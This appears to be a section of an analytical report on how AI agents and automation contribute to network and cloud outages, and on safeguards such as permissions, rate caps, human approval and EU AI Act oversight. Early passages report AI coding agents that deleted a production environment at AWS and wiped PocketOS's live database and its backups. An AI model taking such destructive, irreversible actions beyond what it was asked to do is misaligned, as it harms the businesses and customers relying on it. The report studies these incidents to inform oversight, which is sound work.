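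The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

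Broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why Kiro chose it. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the permissions, but an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step into it. If Kiro's goal was only to end up with a working environment, deleting the old one and building another would have met it, because the hours without one didn't count. The goal would then have had the same kind of omission as in the case of the valley that lost its only cell. But neither side has published the instruction Kiro received, so this explanation is a guess.

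The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called both outages small but foreseeable. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if an agent disrupted an internal system outside AWS, but the first suggests that something did happen.

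After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. But a reviewer could catch an engineer's mistake in setting permissions as well as an agent's bad plan, so the new rule doesn't show whether the engineer or the agent was to blame.

A month later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about several outages. Fortune (2026) relays the newspaper's account of internal documents, which described a "trend of incidents" with wide effects and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. That phrase covers much more than agents acting alone, and could include code that an engineer requested from a model, checked and then installed.

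### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS incident in April 2026 did more lasting damage. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor misinterpreted a routine task and erased the company's live database and all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, and rental businesses lost reservations and customer records. The OECD entry's summary is AI-generated, so its details are less reliable than a first-hand account.

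The outage lasted 12,000 times as long as the deletion. A backup normally limits the damage from a mistake like this, but not if the same agent can delete the backup. Telecom operators also store data that would be hard to rebuild, such as records of which customers may use the network. By contrast, an agent that chooses a bad antenna setting can usually reverse it.

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented telecom outage appears to have started with an AI agent's decision. Since operators let agents make few changes in the core network, the lack of cases is only weak evidence that agents would be safe there.

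### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in the United States in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) describes how officials had to respond to speculation about everything from attackers to "unchecked AI". *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) covers the four main outages.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause in Gioino's account |
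|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Outlook and Teams, for almost 24 hours | None given |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic control's network | Unstable old equipment |
| 16 November | Chase | Customers' access to their money | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | Faulty internal update |

The FAA's failure is the most relevant case because it occurred in a telecommunications network, which the contractor L3Harris runs. At about 3:30 pm Eastern time, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 pm. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to *L3Harris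 blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026).

L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible and that moving one circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse. The routers then flooded the network with more messages than it could handle. If this is right, a small upgrade had national effects because working equipment reacted badly to it, much as happened at T-Mobile in 2020.

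Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made a device that L3Harris had installed, disputes any blame. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes HPE as saying that its device performed "exactly as it was configured". HPE also says that it doesn't make the router for which L3Harris has requested a software change. Neither company's explanation involves an AI agent. Both companies could be right, since two devices can each follow their configuration and still fail together. The cause may also turn out to be different, as *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry who said that investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

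The timing is also weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about outages, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the week ending 17 November, compared with 1.6 million in a typical week. Nearly 3.9 million of them were about Microsoft. Without those, the total would have been about 2.5 million.

Mark Giles, who heads research at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that the cluster looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 American reports in a day, which happens slightly more than once a week. Suppose that such outages occur independently, at an average of 1.1 a week. The chance of exactly *k* in one week is then

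P(*k*) = *e*^(−1.1) × 1.1^*k* / *k*!

The chances of zero to three outages add up to 97.4%, leaving 2.6% for four or more. Over 52 weeks, chance alone would produce about one week like this. The past year had at least three, counting Christmas week and a week in June, which each had more than four large outages. That suggests some clustering beyond chance, but heavy use at certain times of year could explain it as well as AI could.

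Senator Mark Warner has proposed that AI contributes to outages indirectly, because AI tools find security flaws faster than companies can fix them, and the companies then break their own systems by rushing out patches. Apple's faulty update might fit this pattern, although Apple's explanation doesn't show that the update was a security patch. The FAA's failure fits less well, because L3Harris was in the middle of a long-planned replacement of copper lines.

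Downdetector's figures show that large outages in the United States and Britain have become rarer since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years. But the figures are based on user complaints, which don't reveal what caused an outage, so they can't rule out that hurried patches caused some of November's failures.

### What operators' success figures measure

The Finnish operator Elisa has the longest record among operators that credit automation with better reliability. Its incidents fell by 83% over fifteen years, according to TelcoTitans, while data traffic grew more than twentyfold and spending stayed flat. Vodafone reports a fall of more than 80% in critical incidents across its European networks in three years. The two figures are not directly comparable because Vodafone's covers only critical incidents.

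| Claim | What it counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Elisa: 83% fewer | Network incidents | Elisa fifteen years earlier |
| Elisa: 15% fewer | Customer complaints | Elisa before it began predicting faults |
| Vodafone: over 80% fewer | Critical incidents in Europe | Vodafone three years earlier |
| Vodafone Germany: half as many | Customers' trouble tickets | Vodafone Germany three years earlier |
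| T-Mobile: 98% within eight hours | Customers who regained coverage after a storm | None stated |

Elisa's figure fell by an average of about 11% a year (0.17^(1/15) ≈ 0.89). Vodafone's fell by an average of about 42% a year, but it covers only critical incidents, which are rare, so the count can change a lot from one year to the next.

The 83% reduction reported in *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%* (Tomás, 2026) covers fifteen years. The comparison therefore starts in about 2011, more than a decade before any operator ran a language-model agent on a live network. Abir Hossain, who is responsible for Elisa's technology strategy, said that by 2016–17 the company already had so many separate tools that it had a "spaghetti of automations". Elisa then rebuilt the system around shared data, and it now uses a digital model to estimate how each change would affect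 customers before making it. The reduction reflects years of automation, data work and checking, and doesn't show what would happen if Elisa handed decisions to an agent.

It also does not show how much of the improvement came from automation. An operator also replaces equipment over fifteen years, and newer equipment may fail less often. A fair test would compare Elisa with a similar network that had modernised without automating, but neither Elisa nor Vodafone offers this comparison.

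Another reason for doubt is that Elisa's software business, Elisa Polystar, reported 71% fewer incidents but only 15% fewer customer complaints in an earlier account by RCR Wireless News. If both figures cover the same period, complaints per incident nearly tripled (0.85 / 0.29 = 2.9). Automation may have removed mainly small faults that few customers noticed. Customers also complain about things that no incident count includes, such as a bill or poor coverage at home. Vodafone Germany's trouble tickets, which fell by half, are a better guide to what customers experience.

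Automation has benefits besides reliability. Nokia's *The game changer* describes how Elisa began turning down its base stations overnight, which cut their electricity use by up to 14%. Elisa was confident that it could reverse the change if demand rose.

### T-Mobile's storm recovery

T-Mobile's figures come from a single event, Winter Storm Fern. The company said its self-organising network and generators restored coverage within one hour to 68% of the customers who had lost it, and within eight hours to 98%. Its technology chief, John Saw, gave Reuters figures of about 66% and 90%. EconoTimes compared the two accounts and found no explanation for the difference.

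The two sources differ on whether 98% or 90% of the affected customers had coverage again at eight hours. That means either 2% or 10% were still without it, a fivefold difference. The sources may have defined recovery differently or counted different sets of customers, but T-Mobile would have to confirm which.

Even the correct percentage wouldn't show how much the software contributed, because generators can restore a site without it. If generators and ordinary repairs alone would have reconnected 60% of customers within an hour, the antenna adjustments accounted for 8 of the 68 percentage points. If that share would have been 20%, the adjustments accounted for 48.

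T-Mobile also reported more than 250,000 extra minutes of operation across its cell sites in over 30 states. That equals about 174 days for one site, or only a little over four hours each for 1,000 sites. Saw's statement that most customers regained service before the power came back is more useful, because it shows that the recovery didn't simply follow grid repairs. But it doesn't separate the antennas' effect from the generators'.

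The storm does show an advantage of automation, because engineers could not easily have made the system's 30,000 antenna adjustments in that time. But the system used the older kind of automation, not a language-model agent.

### Many small faults against one large one

Fewer incidents help customers only if the remaining ones don't become much worse. For example, a hypothetical operator has 100 faults a year, and each loses customers 10,000 hours of service, equivalent to disconnecting 5,000 people for two hours. Together, the faults account for a million lost customer-hours a year. If automation prevents 83% of them, it saves 830,000 customer-hours a year.

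Now suppose that a nationwide outage would disconnect 5 million people for eight hours, or 40 million customer-hours. Automation is worth having only if

extra chance of a national outage per year × 40,000,000 < 830,000

The added chance of a national outage must therefore stay below about 2% a year, or one additional outage every 48 years, for customers to benefit overall. If automation makes such an outage less likely, the operator gains from both fewer routine incidents and a lower risk of a national outage. If automation raises the chance by 5 percentage points, customers lose more than they gain, even though the operator still records few incidents in most years.

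An operator can't tell these cases apart from fifteen years of good results. If the chance of a national outage were 2% each year, an operator would still have a 74% chance of going fifteen years without one (0.98^15). To measure a risk this small, many operators would have to pool their records of agents with similar powers.

The calculation also leaves out how serious each loss is. A failed emergency call can matter more than thousands of hours of slow video, so operators would need to count such calls separately.

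### Who made the change?

The share of outages that people cause doesn't show whether they are riskier than agents, because that share also depends on how many changes each makes. Defenders of automation often overlook this when they point out that people cause many outages. The same limit applies to the finding by Huang and colleagues that about 45% of metastable failures were due to engineers' errors and undetected bugs. The figures below are invented.

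| | Changes | Outages | Outages per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Agents | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

People cause 83% of the outages here, but an agent's change is twice as likely to go wrong as a person's. This comparison would understate the agents' risk if they handled only easy changes, as they might while operators are testing them.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support that, the company would need to publish how many changes it made and how many failed, with and without the tools, grouped by the difficulty of the change. The number of incidents alone can't show whether the tools make mistakes more common, because wider use would produce more incidents even if each change were as safe as before. Amazon's leadership set a target of 80% weekly use for its coding agent, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS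 outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Official statistics could eventually provide better evidence, but only if they record whether an agent was involved. In Finland, operators must report significant incidents to the regulator, Traficom, which publishes the numbers and causes every six months. Traficom grades each incident by the service affected, the size of the area and the number of users. An agent's mistake therefore gets the same grade as an engineer's mistake with the same effects, and may not count as significant if it affects few people.

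Cause categories can also hide an agent's role. If an agent works with an engineer's permissions, an operator could reasonably record its mistake as human error, which is how Amazon classifies the Kiro incident. The FCC's inquiries into the T-Mobile and AT&T outages were detailed enough to separate people's actions from automatic responses, but both outages were nationwide. For smaller incidents, a regulator would learn about an agent's role only by asking who or what chose the change, separately from asking who had authority over it.

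## Why do engineers lose the ability to step in?

Operators that let agents change a network usually plan for an engineer to stop the agent or reverse its changes if something goes wrong. This works only if the engineer can still reach the equipment and has time to find the cause. In July 2022, engineers at the Canadian operator Rogers lost their own connections in the outage they had to repair. An algorithm had rated the change that caused the outage as low-risk, so they had also missed a good chance to prevent it.

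### One deleted filter at Rogers

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, describes what happened. Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. Distribution routers at the edge of this core had learned the full list of routes to the rest of the internet through BGP. A filter stopped them from passing the whole list to the core routers.

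At 4:43 am Eastern time on 8 July, staff deleted the filter while tidying up configuration files. The distribution routers then flooded the core routers with routes, exhausting their memory and processing power. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 am Rogers had a national outage. More than 12 million customers lost service. The outage also disrupted electronic payments and prevented many people from calling 911. Rogers restored service gradually until 7 am the next day, about 26 hours after the network failed.

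A limit on how many routes each core router would accept could have prevented the crash. The industry had developed such precautions in response to similar mistakes, but Rogers had not set a limit. People made the original mistake, and ordinary routing software spread it. No AI agent appears in Xona's account.

### How the risk score fell

Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each change, and the rating determined how much checking the change needed. The algorithm rated the first phase of the upgrade "High" and later phases "Medium". By the sixth phase the rating was "Low", because the algorithm lowered a change's risk rating after earlier successes. As a result, staff did not have to seek higher approval, give the change extra scrutiny or test it in a laboratory. Rogers also audited the settings in each change, but the audit did not flag the error.

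Five successful phases were weak evidence of safety, even if every phase carried the same risk. If each had a 10% chance of causing an outage, all five would still go well 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The phases also involved different changes. Earlier successes might have shown that the team worked carefully, but they couldn't show how the core would behave without the filter, because the filter was still there.

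A good record also doesn't reduce the damage that a failure would do. Suppose the earlier successes had justified lowering the estimated chance of an outage to 0.5%. An outage of Rogers' size would still give an expected loss of

0.005 × 12,000,000 customers × 26 hours = 1,560,000 customer-hours

By comparison, a change with a 50% chance of disconnecting 1,000 people for two hours has an expected loss of only 1,000 customer-hours. A score based mainly on past success could easily rank the second change as riskier.

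The checks may have helped produce the good record. The first phase's "High" rating presumably led to tests and approvals that the sixth phase went without. If so, the early successes showed that the upgrade was safe with those checks, yet they led the algorithm to drop the checks.

Xona Partners found that the "Low" rating went against industry practice, which is to class such routing changes as high-risk and require a laboratory test. Rogers has since written a new algorithm that would have rated the change "High", because it puts changes of this type in a restricted class with stricter approval. Xona considers the new algorithm more comprehensive but complex, and thinks its effectiveness can only be judged in real use.

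### Should an agent earn authority through its record?

Operators face a similar decision about agents. They could let an agent recommend changes at first, then make small ones, and then larger ones as its record grows.

There is a good case for using an agent's record to decide how closely to check its changes. Without a record, an operator has to rely on simulations and the vendor's assurances. Companies already give new engineers more responsibility as they prove themselves. Checking every change as thoroughly as the riskiest one would also leave less laboratory time and less of senior engineers' attention for the dangerous changes. And if an agent makes fewer mistakes than people, ignoring its record means more outages. Rogers' algorithm had the sensible purpose of concentrating checks where they were most needed.

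The difficulty is how long the record has to be. If each change has a chance *p* of causing a serious failure, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rule of thumb for large *n*. After *n* independent changes without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that

*p* < 3 / *n*

Showing that fewer than one change in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 changes without a failure. T-Mobile's self-organising network made that many antenna adjustments in a single storm, although adjustments in the same storm are far from independent. At 100 major core changes a year, reaching 30,000 would take 300 years.

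An agent can earn authority over antennas fairly quickly, but its record there is weak evidence of how it would handle the core network. Some of that record also stops applying if the operator replaces the agent's language model, since the new model may make different mistakes.

Operators also need to decide what counts as a failure. While an engineer approves each proposal, the outage log reflects the combined performance of the agent and the engineer, so it may contain no outages even if the engineer has blocked three dangerous proposals. An operator that wants to remove the engineer should count those three proposals as failures.

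### Repairing a network without the network

At Rogers, just finding the cause took more than half the outage. The times below are measured from the deletion of the filter.

| Time after the deletion | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Core equipment begins to fail |
| 15 minutes | The national outage begins |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Rogers' technology chief alerts two rival operators and warns of possible cyberattacks |
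| About 2 hours | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 911 networks |
| Almost 5 hours | Rogers sends other operators' SIM cards to remote sites |
| About 14 hours | Engineers find the cause |
| 26 hours 17 minutes | The outage ends |

Engineers normally inspect and change equipment through a management network. Rogers' management network ran over the same core that had just failed, so staff could not reach the routers remotely. T-Mobile's engineers had lost remote access in a similar way in 2020. Rogers' operations centre also had no backup connection from another company, so technicians had to travel to the equipment.

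Most of the staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. Rogers had a procedure for calling in an emergency team, but many team members were hard to reach. None of the emergency drills Rogers held before the outage had revealed this problem.

Without access to the routers, engineers couldn't read the error logs. They had also made several changes that night, and two looked like possible causes. At first they focused on the crashed core routers rather than the distribution routers flooding them. If Rogers had made only one change, engineers could have reversed it as soon as they reached the equipment, without first working out why it had failed.

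An agent would have the same weakness if it worked through the management network. After breaking the core, it could not measure the damage or reverse its change, and engineers could not send it a command to stop. Stopping it would not be enough anyway, because once the filter was gone, the routers brought down the network without further instructions.

Rogers handled one part of the recovery well. It limited how quickly phones could register again, a lesson from its April 2021 outage, and so avoided the kind of registration surge that later prolonged AT&T's outage. However, it had not fully applied the lessons of 2021 to the core.

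Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and given its emergency teams other operators' SIM cards. It is also separating the mobile core from the fixed-line core, and plans to spend 261 million Canadian dollars on this. It now automates parts of its process for making changes, which should reduce manual errors. Xona Partners supports the automation but advises Rogers to keep auditing the new tools in case they cause an outage.

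### Facebook's backup connection also failed

A separate connection doesn't guarantee engineers access. On 4 October 2021 Facebook (now Meta) disconnected all its data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command issued during routine maintenance had taken down every connection in its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command was meant to assess the backbone's capacity. An audit tool should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

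An automatic safety response then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its services, stop advertising their own addresses if they can't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another site instead. When the whole backbone went down, the DNS servers at every site stopped advertising their addresses, although the servers were still working. As with AWS's health checks, a failed connection counted as evidence of a local fault.

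Facebook had an out-of-band network, a separate way to reach its equipment when the main network fails, but that was down too. Facebook didn't explain why in its account of the outage. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges no longer opened office doors.

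Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but security measures slowed them down, because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

Restoring everything at once could have caused new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems. So Facebook's engineers brought services back gradually. They had practised this in drills that took whole regions offline, but they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

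Facebook considers tighter everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but a telecom operator has to weigh the trade-off differently because people depend on its network for emergency calls. But a separate management network gives attackers another way in, so an operator can't simply make it as easy to use as possible.

In Communications of the ACM, the security expert Johnny Young calls it alarming that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. Automatic checks on agents carry the same risk. The command was meant only to assess capacity, but it could also disconnect the backbone. An operator that restricts an agent to taking measurements therefore has to check what its commands can do, as well as what they are for.

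### What is a person's approval worth?

Nobody can approve every decision a fast controller makes. An xApp with a cycle of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second makes 60 to 6,000 decisions in the minute an engineer might need to judge one. People can set the controller's limits in advance or correct it afterwards, but a correction may come too late. In the Rogers outage, for example, the core began to fail within two minutes.

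Approval is more useful for planned changes. Rogers' upgrade had been under way for weeks, so a senior engineer would have had time to question deleting the filter, and a laboratory would have had time to test it. AT&T's 2024 outage also followed a planned change, which nobody had reviewed.

Approval can become a formality when people have to give it many times a day. Suppose a hypothetical agent submits 200 proposals a day, and one in 1,000 would cause an outage. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. The reviewer sees a dangerous proposal about once every five days, and someone who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time.

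| Reviewer | Dangerous proposals in a year | Caught | Approved | Share of all proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, catches 90% | 73 | 66 | 7 | 99.91% |
| Inattentive, catches 30% | 73 | 22 | 51 | 99.97% |

The inattentive reviewer lets through about seven times as many outages as the attentive one, yet their approval rates are almost the same. An operator that tracks only its staff's approval rates would not notice the difference. It could learn more by occasionally adding a proposal it knows to be bad and recording whether the reviewer rejects it.

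Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on the output of automated systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how European law requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to help users stay aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address the bias's causes in a system's design and the context of its use. For example, a vendor can put a warning in the manual, but the operator decides whether an engineer reviews 200 proposals a day or five. Their paper is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss mistakes.

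Rogers is a good example of how context matters, although its staff relied on a risk score rather than an AI system's advice. A warning about automation bias would probably have made little difference, because the company's procedure let staff skip further checks when the score was low.

A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. People can misjudge an AI system's decisions, partly because it isn't always clear how the system reached them. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own explanation has little basis for disagreeing. Independent evidence, such as a laboratory test, gives the reviewer something to compare with the proposal. At Rogers, a test might have shown the core routers crashing if the laboratory had resembled the live network closely enough.

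### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the oversight rules, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

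- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action of a network controller. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even there it allows exceptions.

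A stop button is harder to provide for a network than for a single machine. AWS could freeze its address automation for days, but Google's network kept working for only several minutes without its control programs. Stopping the automation can therefore be safe in one system and cause an outage in another. The button also needs a connection that works when the network has failed, a requirement that Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention.

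These duties probably would not apply to most network agents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used solely for aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation that are unrelated to safety. Under draft guidance in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, for example, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but one that optimises a network or predicts its load is not.

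According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, another condition is that the authorities have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The firm also reads the draft as covering only systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm.

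But the amended Act also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, even if its only purpose is optimisation. The energy-saving controller described earlier, which left ten people unable to call an ambulance, could fall under this rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) suggest otherwise, because they treat network optimisation as having no direct safety function. However, they date from May, before the EU adopted the amendment, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

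The duties are also not yet in force. The amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and run it without these duties until its design changes significantly. The operator and the regulator may well disagree about whether replacing an agent's language model counts as such a change.

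## Which safeguards work, and what are their limits?

Operators can restrict what an agent may do, test or check each change before it reaches the network, and reverse changes that turn out badly. The strongest evidence from working networks supports limiting how much and how fast software can change the network. Researchers have tested most of the newer safeguards for agents only in simulation.

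### Limits set in advance

The simplest limit on an agent is a list of permissions. TM Forum describes a coordination trial, shown in Copenhagen in June 2026, in which every agent registered what it could change, where it could act and which services it could affect. Registration reveals overlaps between agents before those overlaps cause harm. Janz and colleagues, whose draft classifies conflicts between agents, recommend making such limits the outermost safeguard, so that a forbidden action is never an option.

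Permissions work the same way for a script, a learned controller and a language model because they don't depend on how the software chooses its actions. Constrained reinforcement learning is less dependable because its limits tend to hold only on average. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, controllers trained this way meet their limits most reliably near the end of training, so they still need checks during operation.

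Individually permitted actions can cause harm when combined. Suppose an agent is allowed to lower any cell's power and to switch off any cell whose area a neighbour also covers. If it switches off cell B because cell A covers the same streets, and then lowers A's power, some of those streets lose service even though both steps were permitted.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a rule that requires approval when an agent that has read data tries to send something to an unapproved destination. They replayed recordings of general software agents, some of which attackers had tricked into harmful actions. The rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for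 the simpler rule. The whole improvement came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data, so the result may not carry over to network commands.

Caps on the size and rate of changes limit the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. An agent limited to switching off five cells an hour can still switch off 40 during an eight-hour night, so the operator also needs to cap the total. The ARPANET limited how much a link's cost could change in one update, which helped contain its oscillations, and Rogers avoided a registration surge in 2022 by limiting how quickly phones could reconnect. Amazon's failover limit follows the same principle.

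A cap can miss a dangerous change if it counts the wrong thing. Deleting one filter at Rogers would have passed any reasonable cap on the number of changes. The route limit that Rogers lacked would probably have worked whether a person or an agent deleted the filter. Limits on the receiving equipment are therefore a useful backup to limits on the agent. Both kinds of limit can also block a legitimate large change, such as an emergency repair.

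### Five ways to settle a conflict

When two permitted actions conflict, the system needs a way to choose between them. For example, the load balancer and the handover controller shared one offset. Setting it to 2 left cell A at 84% load, above its 80% target, with 1.5% of handovers failing. Setting it to 4 cut the load to 76% but raised handover failures to 3.5%, above their 2% limit.

A **priority rule** requires only a ranking of the controllers, so it is fast and easy to explain. But if the handover controller has sole control of the offset, the offset stays at 0 because the controller's own target doesn't require a change, and A stays at 92%. Raising the offset to 2 would relieve A and still meet the handover target, so the rule blocks a harmless action. The compatibility test described earlier can identify some pairs of agents that don't need such a rule. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage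 for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) also includes a milder option that reduces the size of an action instead of cancelling it.

Giving one goal priority over the others is most useful in emergencies. *From Automated to Autonomous* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents for a 5G core that pause all other goals while they repair a serious fault. The agents cut the time to resolve one fault from 36 minutes to 5, another from 14 to 3 and a third from 21 to 12. They saved time on diagnosis, but carrying out the third repair still took 10 minutes. The tests didn't measure what happens when the diagnosis is wrong, which is when pausing the other goals would be most dangerous.

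**Weighted utilities** combine the goals into one score, like the utility function for the stadium. For the two controllers, the operator could use a penalty:

penalty = *a* × (points of load above 80%) + *b* × (points of failed handovers above 2%)

At an offset of 2, the penalty is 4*a*. At an offset of 4, it is 1.5*b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the software chooses an offset of 4 and more calls drop. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, it chooses an offset of 2 and the street stays congested. The weights therefore determine how much congestion to accept to avoid a dropped call, which is a policy choice that can look like a technical setting. Janz and colleagues warn that the method for combining scores can build in such choices unnoticed. In their example, the weights reflect each slice's revenue and exposure to penalties, which favours customers who pay more. The example also limits the delay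 for every slice, so that a high-paying customer can't take everything.

**Markets** let agents bid for a scarce resource such as bandwidth. Each agent must know what the resource is worth to it, but doesn't have to tell a central authority. A market would not help with the offset, because the two controllers have conflicting aims and are not competing for a resource. Janz and colleagues cite a proof by Lovén, one of the draft's authors, and others that a market can match an ideal central planner if the dependencies between services form a simple tree. With more tangled dependencies, prices may never settle. The proof covers only one round of trading, and agents that trade repeatedly can learn to manipulate the market.

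In a **negotiation**, the load balancer might accept a load of 82% if the handover controller accepts an offset of 2.5, at which exactly 2% of handovers would fail. The operator has to specify how much each agent may concede, and an agent that never concedes has an advantage. Exchanging offers also takes time. In their survey of runtime safety for autonomous network control, Belter and Głąbowski consider negotiation suitable mainly for slower control loops.

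**Joint optimisation** searches the settings of all the controllers together. It might find that moving some of A's phones to a third cell satisfies both targets. The software needs a model of how each setting affects each KPI, and the search grows quickly as settings are added. Ten settings with six possible values each have about 60 million combinations (6¹⁰). Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but Wadud and colleagues warn that even bargaining methods, a related approach, would exceed an xApp's one-second time limit with hundreds of conflicting programs.

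Another approach is to train one model to replace several programs, which removes the conflicts between them. Brach del Prever and colleagues object that the operator cannot verify that the combined model behaves as intended.

### Does every conflict need an intervention?

Some conflicts disappear by themselves or do no harm. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, tested a method that first estimates whether a conflict will matter. One program would raise a base station's power to improve coverage, and another would lower it to save energy. The operator required the weakest signal to be at least −95 dBm, where values closer to zero mean a stronger signal.

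The method predicts the signal that would result if both requests went ahead. On earlier runs, 95% of its predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the true value, so it uses that margin:

- If the prediction minus 3.36 is at least −95, it allows both requests.
- If the prediction plus 3.36 is below −95, it intervenes.
- Otherwise, it holds back the power cut and looks again, for at most two cycles of half a second.

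The method allows a power cut if the predicted signal is −90, delays it at −95 and intervenes at −102. When it intervenes, it allows only as much of the cut as keeps the signal at a safe level, which may be none.

The simulation had 13 base stations and 117 devices. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Policy | Throughput (Mbps) | Energy (joules) | Decisions with the signal below the limit |
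|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always wins | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Estimate the harm first | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

In one run with 400 conflicts, the priority rule overrode the energy-saving program every time. The new method intervened 280 times, delayed the power cut 101 times and allowed both requests 19 times. Wadud and colleagues count this as 30% fewer interventions. But a delay also blocks the power cut for a while, and if delays count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5%.

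None of the conflicts that the method allowed led to a signal below the limit, but those decisions made up only about 5% of the total. The signal was still too weak at more than half of all decisions, and in 30 cases even blocking every power cut could not fix it. The method also produced fewer weak signals than the priority rule despite allowing more power cuts, a puzzling result that the paper doesn't explain. The test covered only one pair of programs with a simple link between power and signal, so the benefit might not extend to hidden conflicts.

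### Trying a change on a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a network, where operators can test changes before making them. It is most useful for problems that operators can't find by reading the proposed changes. In an example from Janz and colleagues, one network slice needs more capacity. The radio controller takes it from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, but the transport controller needs seconds or minutes to adjust its routes, and another program is already admitting extra users. The neighbouring slice then misses its delay target, even though every controller worked as designed. A twin could reveal this problem if it modelled the timing of all these programs.

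Vendors have begun to sell tools that test network changes on a digital twin. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud unveils AI framework for telecoms networks*, reports that Google Cloud's framework does this before changes reach the live network. The article gives no figures on how many bad changes the twin catches.

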